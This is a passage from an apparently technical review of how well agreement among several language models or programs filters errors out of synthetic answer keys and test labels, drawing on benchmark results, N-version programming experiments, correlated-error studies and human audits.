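| OlympiadBench (olympiad problems) | 674 | 53% | 27 | 7.5% |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 (US contest) | 60 | 27% | 0 | 0% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 198 | 13% | 6 | 23% |
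| MMLU-Pro (many subjects, ten options) | 1,000 | 48% | 143 | 30% |

Liu mainly reports what the paper calls the shared-error floor, the share of all problems on which the panel is unanimous and wrong. For GPQA this is six out of 198, or 3.0%. A dataset builder who keeps only the unanimous answers needs the error rate among those. The panel agreed on only 26 problems, so 23% of the keys would have been wrong. With so few problems, the true rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 40%. All 16 unanimous answers on AIME were correct, but that is still compatible with an error rate of up to 17%.

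Liu concludes that the floor is near zero in mathematics and higher in science. The floors for MATH-500 and AIME fit that conclusion, but the floor for OlympiadBench is 4.0%, higher than for GPQA, so difficulty may matter as much as subject.

Accepting three matching answers out of four keeps more problems but adds errors. On OlympiadBench, the yield rises from 53% to 72% and the error rate from 7.5% to 11.2%. On GPQA, the yield rises from 13% to 31% and the error rate from 23% to 31%.

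A panel of different models found the right answer more often than repeated samples from one model. On AIME 2024, the majority answer from 32 Qwen3-235B samples was right 43.3% of the time, while the panel reached 70.0% with four answers. This is probably because errors were less correlated between models of different families (0.47 on average) than between samples from one model (0.68).

Self-consistency was better at separating right answers from wrong ones by their level of agreement, which matters more for filtering. Liu compared panels of equal size and accuracy on AIME 2024 and calculated the chance that a correct majority answer had more support than a wrong one. This chance was 10 to 13 percentage points higher for samples from one model. The result is tentative because AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, but it suggests that the panel that is right most often isn't necessarily the best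 for deciding which problems to discard.

### A formula for unanimous mistakes

Liu also derives a formula for the shared-error floor. It has four inputs:

- M, the number of models
- a, their average accuracy
- ρ, the average correlation between two models' errors
- s, the shared-misconception rate, which is the chance that a wrong model gives the particular wrong answer that also attracts the others

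The formula assumes that each problem has its own difficulty, drawn from a Beta distribution whose mean is a and whose spread depends on ρ. With k = 1/ρ − 1, the floor is

s^M × [(1 − a)k / k] × [((1 − a)k + 1) / (k + 1)] × … × [((1 − a)k + M − 1) / (k + M − 1)]

The product of the fractions is the chance that all M models are wrong. Multiplying by s^M gives the chance that they are all wrong in the same way.

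Suppose, with invented numbers, that four models have an average accuracy of 0.7 and an error correlation of 0.5, so that k is 1. The fractions are 0.3, 0.65, 0.77 and 0.825. Their product is 12.3%, which is the share of problems that all four models get wrong. If their errors were independent, that share would be 0.8%. The floor is 0.8% if s is 0.5 and 8.1% if s is 0.9. All four models are right on 49.5% of the problems, so the share of wrong answers among the unanimous ones is about 1.5% when s is 0.5 and 14% when s is 0.9.

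Under this formula, adding models always lowers the floor, because s^M shrinks. This result assumes that s is the same for every problem. Suppose wrong answers always match on half of the problems and never match on the other half. The average s is still 0.5, but the floor for four models is 6.2%, eight times as high, and it falls much more slowly as models are added. The earlier example, in which solvers always share a mistake on 5% of the problems, is an extreme case of such variation in s.

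With a single s, the formula predicted a floor of 0.5% for OlympiadBench and 41% for MMLU-Pro, but the true figures were 4.0% and 14.3%. Liu then replaced s with the measured shares of up to six common wrong answers. This reduced the average error of the predictions from 4.6 percentage points to 0.9, but the prediction for OlympiadBench rose only to 2.2%, about half the true figure. Differences in s from problem to problem could explain the remaining gap.

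Measuring the formula's inputs also requires problems with known answers. Liu estimates that a few hundred are enough, provided they come from the same domain. The pattern of common wrong answers can come from other benchmarks, but accuracy and correlation can't. For newly written problems, accuracy and correlation would have to be measured on human-written problems, which may not match the new ones. A calibrated threshold carries the same risk.

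### The six unanimous mistakes on GPQA

Liu examined all six GPQA problems on which the panel was unanimous but marked wrong. In two, the panel was right but the grading program had failed to recognise the answer. One answer gave the two correct pH values in a phrase instead of a list, and the other was "1, 2, and 4" where the benchmark had "1, 2, 4".

Liu counts the other four as real errors.

| Problem | The panel's answer | The benchmark's answer |
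|---|---|---|
| Enthalpy of formation | 1900 kJ/mol | 11.44 kJ/g |
| Source of an absorption line | the 21 cm hydrogen line | the cold atomic interstellar medium |
| Revolutions in a synchrocyclotron (a particle accelerator) | 2500 | 3536 |
| Product of a fluorination reaction | the right compound, without its stereochemistry | the compound with its three-dimensional arrangement specified |

Each of these errors has a recognisable common cause. Chemists usually state enthalpies per mole, and astronomers usually associate a line of that energy with hydrogen. The two numbers for the synchrocyclotron differ by a factor of about √2, which suggests that the four models shared a modelling assumption rather than making separate arithmetic errors. In the chemistry problem, all four models left out the same details.

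The enthalpy answer may not be wrong, because 1900 kJ/mol and 11.44 kJ/g are the same quantity in different units. If the question didn't specify a unit, the panel's answer would be an acceptable key. If only the four cases count as errors, the error rate among the 26 unanimous answers is 15% instead of 23%.

The cases also raise doubts about the grading. Liu describes GPQA as a multiple-choice test graded by option letter, but the answers in these cases are numbers, phrases and compounds. If the program compared them strictly, it may also have rejected correct answers elsewhere, which would help explain why the panel's overall accuracy on GPQA was only 36.9%. The mathematics results are also inconsistent, since the case study reports no unanimous mistakes in 530 pooled problems, but the paper's floor of 0.4% for MATH-500 implies two.

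### Fifteen models on Colombian law

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 four-option multiple-choice questions that legal experts had reviewed. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions. The best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%.

When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Two models choosing at random among the three wrong options would match a third of the time. The 87% may be somewhat inflated if it includes questions that only one model missed, because those questions have no second wrong answer that could differ.

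Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting doesn't help, because the models get the same questions wrong. Shared errors clearly matter, since 15 independent models with this panel's average accuracy of 74.6% would produce a correct majority about 98% of the time. But the panel was also uneven, with its weakest model at 57.7%, and all votes counted equally. The majority vote was still more accurate than 11 of the 15 models.

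In *Learning to Trust the Crowd*, Kallem (2026) found a similar gap with three small open models on four sets of questions. The majority vote was 3.5 percentage points less accurate than the best single model.

If one model is clearly the strongest, its answers may therefore make better keys than the majority's. But a unanimity rule indicates which problems to discard, which a single answer from one model cannot do. All 15 models were right on 95 of the Colombian questions and all were wrong on five. Requiring unanimity would have kept between 95 and 100 questions, only about a third of the total, with an error rate of at most 5%, compared with 15.7% for a majority vote that keeps every question.

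Of the five questions that every model missed, one referred to a resolution that the models hadn't been given, one was ambiguous, one depended on a contested doctrine, and two had "both" or "none" as the correct option. So not all five tested legal knowledge. Problems written by a model can have the same flaws.

### Why agreement on multiple choice is weaker evidence

How often solvers agree by chance depends on how many wrong answers are available. The figures in the table apply when every solver is wrong and picks at random among the wrong answers.

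| Wrong answers available | Two solvers match | Three match | Four match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (yes or no) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 (four options) | 33% | 11% | 3.7% |
| 9 (ten options) | 11% | 1.2% | 0.14% |
| 99 | 1.0% | 0.01% | 0.0001% |

An open numerical question usually has very many possible wrong answers, so two unrelated mistakes seldom lead to the same number. AIME answers, for example, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so wrong answers are unlikely to match by chance. But a question that asks how many real roots an equation has may have only three or four plausible answers, and agreement is then no better evidence of a correct answer than it is on a multiple-choice question.

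Random guessing explains only a small share of the 143 unanimous mistakes on MMLU-Pro, though Liu attributes them to the multiple-choice format forcing wrong answers to coincide. The panel's overall answer was wrong on 542 of the 1,000 questions, so all four models can have been wrong on at most that many. If they had picked at random among nine wrong options, all four would have matched on fewer than one question on average. The models must have tended to choose the same options, or some of the benchmark's own answers are wrong.

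Multiple-choice questions make solvers more likely to agree on a wrong answer. Question writers often base wrong options on common mistakes. A solver whose value isn't listed may also pick the nearest option, so solvers with different wrong values can end up with the same letter. For a training set, removing the options and asking for the value would make agreement more informative, provided the question still has a single answer.

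### When training weakens the link

Filtering answers by an agreement threshold relies on answers with more agreement being more likely to be right. Jukić and Titov (2026), in *Geometric Self-Distillation for Reasoning Generalization*, found that one common kind of training can make them less likely to be right.

Jukić and Titov study training in which a model learns from its own predictions. One copy, the teacher, is given a correct solution to each problem, and the other, the student, learns to predict the same next words without it. The standard method minimises forward KL divergence, a measure of difference between probability distributions that penalises the student heavily for giving low probability to words the teacher rates as likely. The teacher can be very confident because it has the solution, and the student learns to be equally confident without it. Their alternative, GeoSD,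 gives less weight to words the student rates as unlikely and limits how quickly the student's predictions change.

They then sampled 16 solutions to each problem from four mathematics benchmarks not used in training. The problems with more than 60% agreement fall into several groups, ordered from lowest to highest agreement.

| Training method | Majority answer right, lowest agreement above 60% | Majority answer right, highest agreement |
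|---|---|---|
| GeoSD | 60% | 89% |
| Forward KL | 53% | 43% |

For the model trained with forward KL, a stricter threshold would have produced worse keys. Even at the highest level of agreement, 57% of the majority answers were wrong. Jukić and Titov define false consensus as at least 75% of the samples agreeing on a wrong answer. Among problems where the majority was wrong, false consensus was most common after forward KL training and least common after GeoSD.

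They trace the effect to points in a solution where the original model spread its probability over several continuations. Forward KL training quickly moves most of the probability to the teacher's first choice, so the samples rarely include the alternatives. GeoSD also makes that choice the most likely, but leaves more probability for the others.

Testing solvers only on familiar kinds of problems might not reveal this. On new problems like those in the training data, forward KL raised the accuracy of Qwen3-8B from 61.4% to 84.1%, slightly above GeoSD's 82.7%. On the four other benchmarks, forward KL lowered accuracy from 51.9% to 43.8%, while GeoSD raised it to 60.5%. Someone choosing by the first result would have picked the forward KL solver, whose agreement was misleading on unfamiliar problems. An agreement threshold set for one version of a model may also be wrong for the next.

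The risk is greater when a model trains on its own votes, because a popular wrong answer earns a reward and becomes more popular. *Co-rewarding* describes this as a self-consistent illusion that can make training collapse. One of its remedies compares answers across reworded versions of the same question. This could expose a misreading caused by the wording, but not a convention the model applies to every version.

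### One final answer or many outputs

Programming problems give solvers much more to agree on. Under the rStar-Coder rule, programs must return the same outputs on at least 50 inputs, so two programs with unrelated bugs are unlikely to match by chance. If they had an independent 90% chance of matching on each input, they would match on all 50 only 0.5% of the time, whereas two wrong guesses at a four-option question would match a third of the time.

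When programs disagree, a developer can see which inputs gave different outputs and perhaps find the cause. Comparing two final answers shows only whether they match. A wrong derivation can still produce the right final answer, for instance when two sign errors cancel, which matters if the pipeline also stores the worked solution.

If two programs differ on only one legal input in a hundred, a test with 50 random inputs will miss the difference 61% of the time. Comparing their outputs also can't expose a misreading of the problem that both programs share, however many inputs are used.

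Liu tested this kind of agreement on HumanEval+. The four models each wrote a program for each of the 164 problems, and the programs counted as agreeing if they returned identical outputs on all of the roughly 25 test inputs per problem. All four agreed on 147 problems, but the unanimous programs failed the benchmark's tests on seven of these (4.8%). On MATH-500, only 0.5% of the unanimous answers were wrong, even though each was a single value. The problems differ too much to compare these rates directly. But programs are very unlikely to match on 25 outputs by chance, so the seven failures probably came from shared mistakes or from inputs that didn't expose the bugs.

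## Studies of whether separate solvers make the same mistakes

Software engineers studied this question long before language models could write programs. In N-version programming, several teams independently write the same program from one specification. All the versions then run on each input, and the system uses the output that most of them return. A bug in one version does no harm as long as most of the others get that input right.

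Some engineers also proposed checking two versions of a program against each other, much as an agreement filter does. They would run both on many inputs and assume the output was right whenever the two agreed, so they would not have to work out the correct outputs themselves. Both uses depend on separately written programs rarely failing on the same input.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

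In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each write a program for a simplified anti-missile system. The program reads up to 100 radar points, checks 15 conditions (for example, whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius) and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Each run produces 241 true-or-false results.

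The students could not discuss the work, and each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted 28th program. They counted a program as failing on an input if it crashed or got any of its 241 results wrong.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two on which eight programs failed. If failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 inputs. The figure of 126 follows from the published test statistic, which puts the observed count about 100 standard deviations above the expected one.

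Contact between students is unlikely to explain the common faults, because these faults affected programs from both universities. One program from Virginia and one from Irvine failed on the same 325 inputs.

About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. In one case, programmers had to check whether three points lie on a straight line. They tested whether the angle at one point was zero but forgot that it could also be 180 degrees. This mistake made one program fail on 231 inputs and another on 37 of the same inputs.

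In another case, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the task required. This fault caused between 71 and 206 failures per program, but only eight inputs made more than one program fail because of it. The same mistake can therefore make programs fail on different inputs, where comparing their outputs would expose it.

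Knight and Leveson believe that none of the common faults came from ambiguous wording in the specification, which researchers had already corrected after an earlier experiment.

### Uneven difficulty is enough

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had shown why programs can fail together even if their authors never meet. For each input x, let θ(x) be the share of all possible programmers whose program would fail on it. If two programmers are a random draw from that population, both their programs fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this gives

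chance that both fail = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is what independence predicts. The second is zero only if θ is the same for practically every input, so programs fail independently only if all inputs are equally difficult.

Suppose 30% of programs fail on 1% of the inputs and none fail on the rest. A program then fails on 0.3% of inputs on average. If failures were independent, two randomly chosen programs would both fail on 0.0009% of inputs. They actually both fail on 1% × 0.3², or 0.09%, which is a hundred times as often.

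The programmers in this model are drawn independently, as CodeT assumes its samples are, but their failures need not be independent. Voting increases the chance of failure on any input where θ is above one half.

Eckhardt and Lee count every case where programs fail on the same input, whether or not the wrong outputs match, because either kind of failure endangers a safety system. An agreement filter for an answer key misses an error only if the wrong outputs match, so counts of joint failures are an upper limit on the errors it would miss.

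### Hatton's defence of voting

Voting helps less when programs tend to fail on the same inputs, but it can still help. Les Hatton argued in 1997 that three programs of ordinary quality can be more reliable together than one excellent program that took the same total effort. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, examined this argument with data from the student experiment. A single program failed on about 700 inputs per million on average, while a majority vote of three failed on 37, a 19-fold reduction. If the failures had been independent, the vote would have failed on about one input per million.

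One program accounted for about half of all the failures, and most of its failures were not shared by any other program. Voting among three solvers corrects unshared failures like these because the other two solvers outvote the one that is wrong.

Hatton also expected the advantage of voting to grow as the programs got better, but Littlewood and colleagues disagree. They imitated a better development process by removing the worst programs one at a time. The factor fell from 19 to 7 after four removals, then rose unevenly to 92 after 15. In a second experiment, with 20 programs under six sets of conditions, it ranged from 2 to 64 and was generally smaller when the programs were more reliable. They conclude that nobody can safely predict whether dependence will rise or fall as programs improve. The same doubt applies to language models, since a better solver may stop making careless errors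 but still make the ones it shares with other solvers.

### The same task given to coding agents

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the 1986 experiment with language models that can use tools and revise their own work. They used the original specification and again a million random inputs. They ran 23 models in five agent systems, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and asked each model for one program each in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200-test screening.

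Of the 48 programs, 27 never failed. Two or more programs failed on the same input for 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. This 3.7-fold excess is smaller than the tenfold excess among the students, but it doesn't account for how many programs failed on each input.

The agents' shared failures were heavily concentrated. Among the 21 programs that failed, 121 of the 210 possible pairs failed on exactly the same inputs. That number is only possible if 16 programs shared one set of failed inputs and two others shared a different set. Two more programs apparently failed on all 419 inputs in the first set and on others too. That assumption reproduces the published voting results exactly.

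The next table compares the two experiments. The last two rows are calculated from the published counts, and every row is an average over all possible choices of programs.

| Failures per million inputs | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One program fails | 702 | 387 |
| A majority of three fails | 37 | 131 |
| Two programs both fail | 13 | 57 |
| Three programs all fail | 1.1 | 20 |

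The agents' programs were individually more reliable than the students', but checking for agreement would have reduced their error rate less. If a tester had trusted any output on which two programs agreed, the students' error rate would have fallen by a factor of at least 54. For the agents, the guaranteed factor is only about seven, and their wrong outputs probably did match, since so many of their programs had the same bug.

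Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for single programs to 131 for trios. 68% of the possible trios never failed, compared with 56% of single programs. The worst trio failed on 419 inputs, and the worst single program failed on 10,469.

On the 419 difficult inputs, 18 of the 48 programs are faulty, so Eckhardt and Lee's θ is 37.5%. Three programs chosen at random have a 31% chance of including at least two of the faulty ones. Because θ is below half, a vote among more programs would do better, and a vote of all 48 would have been right on every input.

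Most of the shared failures came from two conditions about whether three points fit inside a circle. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. The two circles are the same if the triangle has only acute angles, but for a long, flat triangle the circle through the points is much larger. Programs in all three languages made this mistake, and so did several agent systems. None of the 11 Codex programs that passed the screening failed on any input.

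Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. That explanation fits a smaller group of failures, in which some programs written by Gemini compared angles in a way that the specification seems to allow but that gives different results from the reference program in borderline cases. It fits the circle mistake less well, because that mistake is a wrong shortcut for a question with a clear meaning.

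### Twelve models on 224 problems

A single specification may have unusual traps, so *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) used 224 contest problems of medium difficulty, each with a precise statement and one correct output. Twelve models wrote programs in five languages under three styles of prompt: a plain request, a request to reason step by step, and a request for an unconventional solution. Each combination produced five programs. The 59% of programs that passed three basic tests went on to a larger suite of ten ordinary tests and about 21 edge cases per problem.

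For each pair of programs, Nogueira and colleagues compared the number of tests that both failed with the number expected if the failures were independent. The pair's score is the difference in standard deviations, so a score of zero means that the two numbers are equal. Two programs that each fail four of ten tests would share 1.6 failures on average by chance. If they fail the same four, they score 3.

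The average score was 2.04 on ordinary tests and 3.39 on edge cases. On the average problem, about two-thirds of the pairs overlapped significantly more than chance would explain. Uneven difficulty accounts for part of the excess overlap, because the chance calculation treats all tests within each category as equally hard.

Voting raised average reliability from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for three and 0.91 for five. Nogueira and colleagues define reliability as the share of cases in which every test passes, but this seems inconsistent with their finding that only 68% of the programs that survived screening passed every test. The comparisons between groups are probably more dependable than the absolute reliability values.

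To make those comparisons, they divided the gain from voting by the gain that independent failures would have produced.

| What the three programs have in common | Share of the possible gain, if they share it | If they differ in it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 27% | 44% |
| Programming language | 37% | 44% |
| Prompt style | 41% | 44% |

Changing the model helps most, and changing the prompt makes little difference. Five programs from one model achieved 24% of the possible gain, a slightly smaller share than three programs did. Even programs from different models achieved less than half of it.

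The choice of models also made a large difference. The pair whose failures were least related, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, realised 59% of the possible gain with three programs. But even the most reliable pair, GPT-OSS and GPT-4.1-mini, had a reliability of 0.97, lower than the 0.98 of GPT-OSS alone. As with the Colombian law questions, a vote that includes weaker solvers can be less accurate than the best solver alone.

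Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 partly correct programs from 15 problems. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same underlying fault. They used only overall quantities, such as the size of the grid, although the task depended on how values were arranged in it. Programs can therefore share a misunderstanding even when their overlap score is low.

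Other shared failures don't put wrong labels into an answer key. On one problem, 254 programs used a slow method and ran out of time on the same large inputs. A program that times out returns no output, so it can't win a vote. These failures only make the filter discard some usable problems.

### Wrong answers that match

Multiple-choice questions make it possible to count directly how often two models give the same wrong answer. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) analysed two public leaderboards. Hugging Face's had answers from 349 models to 12,032 questions, and Stanford's Helm had answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions.

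When two models were both wrong on a Helm question, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Every pair of models on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on Helm agreed on wrong answers more often than chance. The four models in Liu's jury, which sometimes all gave the same wrong answer, are an example of this very common pattern.

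Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors, but models from different companies may not be separate solvers either. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues know of no public statement that the two are related.

When two models both got a question wrong, they were more likely to give the same wrong answer if they were more accurate overall, even after controlling for company and, where known, architecture and size. The regression for Helm predicts that two models from different companies will give the same wrong answer on about 74% of the questions they both miss if each is one standard deviation above average in accuracy, and on about 52% if each is one standard deviation below.

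Kim and colleagues don't establish the reason, but they suggest that newer models may be converging and cite research finding that different models represent text internally in similar ways. The kinds of questions that models miss could also contribute. Two strong models are both wrong mainly on hard questions, which may have one especially tempting wrong option, while weak models also miss easy questions for unrelated reasons. Errors in the benchmark's answer key would have the same effect, because two strong models would both choose the correct option and be counted as making the same mistake.

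Stronger solvers are still the better choice for a filter. In an example with invented joint error rates, two models are each right on 90% of questions and both wrong on 5%, and they give the same wrong answer in 74% of those joint errors. A filter that keeps the answers they agree on would keep the right answer for 85% of questions and a wrong one for 3.7%, so about 4% of the kept keys would be wrong. If the two models are instead each right on 60% of questions and both wrong on 25%, and 52% of their joint errors match, about 22% of the kept keys would be wrong. Better solvers make fewer errors, although a larger share of those errors gets past a comparison with another good solver.

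In Nogueira and colleagues' programming study, the stronger models' failures were less like those of other models. This seems to contradict the finding above, but the two studies measure different things. Nogueira and colleagues check whether two programs fail on the same tests, and their weaker models often shared simple faults such as the slow method. Kim and colleagues check whether two models give the same answer to questions they both got wrong. Two strong models could fail on few of the same tests but still tend to give the same wrong answer when both are wrong.

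Shared errors also distort any audit that treats another model's answers as correct. Kim and colleagues graded models against the answers of a more accurate model and found that the weaker ones scored too high, because a wrong answer counted as right whenever the more accurate model had made the same mistake. When a stronger model is used to measure the accuracy of synthetic keys, as it was for R-Zero, the figure could be too high for the same reason.

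### Predicting which models fail together

To find solvers that make different errors, a builder would normally need problems with known answers. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for a sign of shared errors in ordinary text. Each of 38 models wrote 50 responses to each of 100 open-ended prompts. Tieman and Markou then measured how much space a compression program saves by compressing two models' responses together instead of separately. A large saving means the texts share many sequences.

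Texts can also compress well together just because they use the same characters at similar rates. To correct for this, they repeated the measurement on responses with the bytes shuffled, and used only the part of the distance that the shuffled versions didn't explain. This leaves differences in how the models order their text, which they take as an indirect sign of differences in how the models generate answers.

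They compared these distances with how often the models gave the same wrong answers on ten separate benchmarks. Models whose text was further apart shared fewer errors. After controlling for the models' accuracy and how similar their responses were in meaning, the average rank correlation was −0.216, with a 95% interval from −0.309 to −0.122. The correlation was negative on all ten benchmarks and strongest on two of the hardest, Humanity's Last Exam (−0.452) and GPQA (−0.340). Difference in meaning had almost no correlation with shared errors after controlling only for accuracy (−0.019).

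A correlation of −0.216 accounts for only about 5% of the variation in rank, so the measure is a weak basis for choosing any particular pair. The most distant pairs still shared more errors than expected by chance, though the excess was about half as large as among the closest pairs. Tieman and Markou compared only pairs of models and didn't test whether a panel chosen this way votes more accurately.

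### One model or two in X-Coder's vote

Wu and colleagues tested mixed voting as a way to label test inputs. They used the same 500 TACO problems and inputs throughout and changed only the programs that voted.

| Programs voting on each input | Correct labels | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Four from R1-0528 | 89.91% | 10.09% |
| Two from R1-0528, two from Qwen3-235B | 92.55% | 7.45% |
| Four from R1-0528, four from Qwen3-235B | 92.94% | 7.06% |

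Replacing two of the four R1 programs with programs from Qwen removed about a quarter of the wrong labels. Doubling the number of programs in the mixed group removed only about one in twenty of the remaining wrong labels. In the other studies, too, adding a second model helped more than adding samples.

The comparison doesn't include four programs from Qwen alone. If Qwen is the better solver on these problems, some or all of the 2.64-point gain could come from its accuracy rather than from the mixture, so the comparison doesn't show how much diversity adds.

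In the paper's main back-test, four R1 programs reached 94.39% accuracy, which is higher than either mixed group. The paper doesn't say whether the two experiments used the same 500 problems. If the problems differ, chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap, because samples of this size would differ by 4.5 points less than once in a hundred times, even if the labels within each problem were all right or all wrong together. If the problems are the same, drawing new programs should hardly change the accuracy, since going from four programs to 16 in the main back-test changed it by only 0.7 points.

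The gap more likely comes from a difference in procedure, perhaps in the test inputs or in how crashing programs are handled. Until Wu and colleagues explain it, the gain from mixing is meaningful only within the one table.

### What can separate the mistakes

Shared errors have several sources, and a change that removes one may not affect another. The table lists these sources, and its first three columns draw mainly on the studies above. None of those studies tested a different kind of artifact, so the last column is based on reasoning and on the back-tests described earlier.

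| Source of the shared error | Different model | Different prompt | Different programming language | Different kind of artifact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous wording | sometimes | only if it rewords the problem | no | no, if it comes from the same text |
| Common conventions | rarely | yes, if it states the required form | no | yes, if a checker accepts every valid answer |
| Common training data | partly | hardly | slightly | partly |
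| Missed edge cases | partly | hardly | only for machine-specific faults | often, on small inputs |

When a problem's wording is ambiguous, a second model helps if it happens to choose the other reading. The solvers then disagree and the filter correctly drops the problem, although the disagreement doesn't show which reading the problem's author meant. Nogueira and colleagues changed the instructions for solving a problem but not its statement, so the small effect of their prompts is little evidence of what rewording the statement would do. Rewording can't help if the statement leaves out something a solver needs.

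Mistakes that come from conventions are harder to catch by adding another model, because all the models learned the same conventions from the same textbooks and websites. One such convention in Liu's jury was the unit of an enthalpy. Stating the unit in the question removes the problem, as does using a checker that converts units before comparing answers.

Solvers trained on the same data can also produce the same standard solution, even when it doesn't quite fit a modified problem. Using different models helps only partly, because developers train on much of the same public text. Using different programming languages helps less. The circle mistake appeared in Pascal, Python and Rust, which suggests that the agents chose the method before they wrote any code.

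In Nogueira and colleagues' study, the dependence between solvers' mistakes was strongest on edge cases, where changing the model also made the most difference. Overlap scores for pairs from the same model and pairs from different models differed by 0.78 on edge cases, compared with 0.36 on ordinary tests. Changing the programming language can remove faults that come from the machine, such as integers that overflow in C but not in Python, but it doesn't add a case that the solver left out.

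A brute-force program can provide a difference in process because it needs no list of special cases. For the circle conditions, it could search a fine grid of possible centres instead of using a formula. This would be slow and slightly inexact, but it wouldn't repeat the mistake about flat triangles. The brute-force labels in HardTests and the two routes in DuET also rely on a difference in process, but they still start from the model's reading of the problem.

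## Human audits of what the filters kept

None of the evidence so far comes from people checking the synthetic keys. Probability models use assumed error rates, while back-tests and studies of shared errors use problems with known answers. A stronger model can solve the synthetic problems again, as one did for R-Zero, but it may repeat the mistakes in the keys. Of the methods covered here, only a human check of a random sample of the kept items measures the error in the training set directly. The result depends on whether the checkers can recognise a wrong key.

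### What an auditor has to decide

For a programming problem, the auditor first decides whether the task is well defined, meaning that the statement has one reasonable reading and every legal input has an answer. If it isn't, there is no correct solution. The auditor then decides whether the selected solution and the test labels are each correct.

Checking the labels takes the most work. A suite can contain 20 outputs, some for inputs with thousands of numbers, and nobody can calculate those by hand. The auditor needs a trusted program and usually has to write it. The selected solution can't serve as that program because its outputs were counted in the vote that set the labels.

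These decisions don't cover weak tests, which an auditor can detect only by looking at the verdicts a key produces. *QUEST* (2026), which trains research agents on synthetic tasks, compared 110 verdicts from its generated checking programs with human judgments. Two verdicts were wrong, both because the program had accepted a wrong answer. *QUEST* also audited 200 tasks from its filtered training set. A single task could have more than 100 grading criteria and 2,000 lines of checking code, and take over an hour to inspect.

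### X-Coder's audit of 150 tasks

Wu and colleagues drew 150 tasks at random from the roughly 200,000 in X-Coder's fine-tuning set and had each judged on three yes-or-no questions. The last two columns are calculated from their percentages.

| Question | Yes | Failures | 95% interval for the failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the task well defined? | 90.0% | 15 | 6% to 16% |
| Is the selected solution correct? | 87.3% | 19 | 8% to 19% |
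| Are the voted labels correct? | 87.3% | 19 | 8% to 19% |

The paper doesn't report how many tasks failed more than one check, so the share with at least one fault could be anywhere from 12.7%, if the failures overlap as much as possible, to 35.3%, if no task failed twice. Solutions and labels failed equally often, which suggests considerable overlap, since one misreading can make both wrong.

The audit's 12.7% for labels can't be compared directly with the back-test's 5.27%, because the audit gave one verdict per task while the back-test counted individual labels. The two figures would be consistent if each affected suite had about eight wrong labels out of 20.

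Both studies report the share of tasks whose selected solution was wrong, which was 15.0% in the back-test and 12.7% in the audit. Chance could easily produce that difference. The synthetic problems are probably harder, so one would expect more wrong solutions on them. The pipeline's stricter selection may have removed some wrong solutions, or the auditors may have missed bugs that true tests would have exposed. Wu and colleagues don't describe the auditors' expertise or say whether they solved the problems themselves.

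The sample also came from the fine-tuning set, but the labels matter most in reinforcement learning. Wu and colleagues say they reserve more strongly verified data for that stage, so the labels used there may be more accurate than the audit suggests.

### Tests with empty outputs

Some X-Coder tasks imitate the website LeetCode and ask for a function, not a complete program that reads input and prints a result. When such a task didn't specify input and output, the pipeline produced tests with empty expected outputs, which caused 94% of the incorrect labels.

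Wu and colleagues don't explain how these labels survived the vote, but each candidate program probably defines the function without calling it, and the pipeline doesn't call it either. All the candidates would then return the same empty output, making the vote unanimous. They would also pass every test in both halves of the suite, so the held-out half couldn't expose the fault. Adding candidates from other models wouldn't help, because their functions would print nothing either.

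In training, such a test passes any program that runs and prints nothing, and fails one that prints the right answer. It also makes the choice of solution arbitrary, since all the candidates tie.

If nearly all the wrong labels came from wholly empty suites of similar size, about 12% of the individual labels in the sample were wrong, more than twice the back-test's rate. The back-test couldn't have revealed this fault because it used well-specified contest problems with true outputs.

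Wu and colleagues added a filter that rejects tasks with this pattern. If the 94% refers to suites, it presumably means 18 of the 19 faulty ones. Removing those 18 tasks would leave one faulty suite among 132, or 0.8%, with a 95% interval that extends to about 4%. Function-style tasks make up 15% of the set, or about 22 in a sample of 150, so the filter would discard most of them.

If the 94% refers to individual labels, more faulty suites could remain. Suppose every suite has 20 tests, eight suites had only empty outputs, and the other 11 faulty suites had one wrong label each. Empty outputs would then account for 160 of 171 wrong labels, also 94%. Removing the eight empty suites would leave 11 faulty ones among 142, or 8%.

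The effect on the selected solutions is even less certain. If 18 of the 19 wrong solutions belong to the rejected tasks, the solution error rate also falls to 0.8%. If none do, it rises to 14%, because the filter would have removed only tasks with correct solutions. Wu and colleagues report no second audit, so nobody has measured the error rate of the data the filter kept.

### How many items to check

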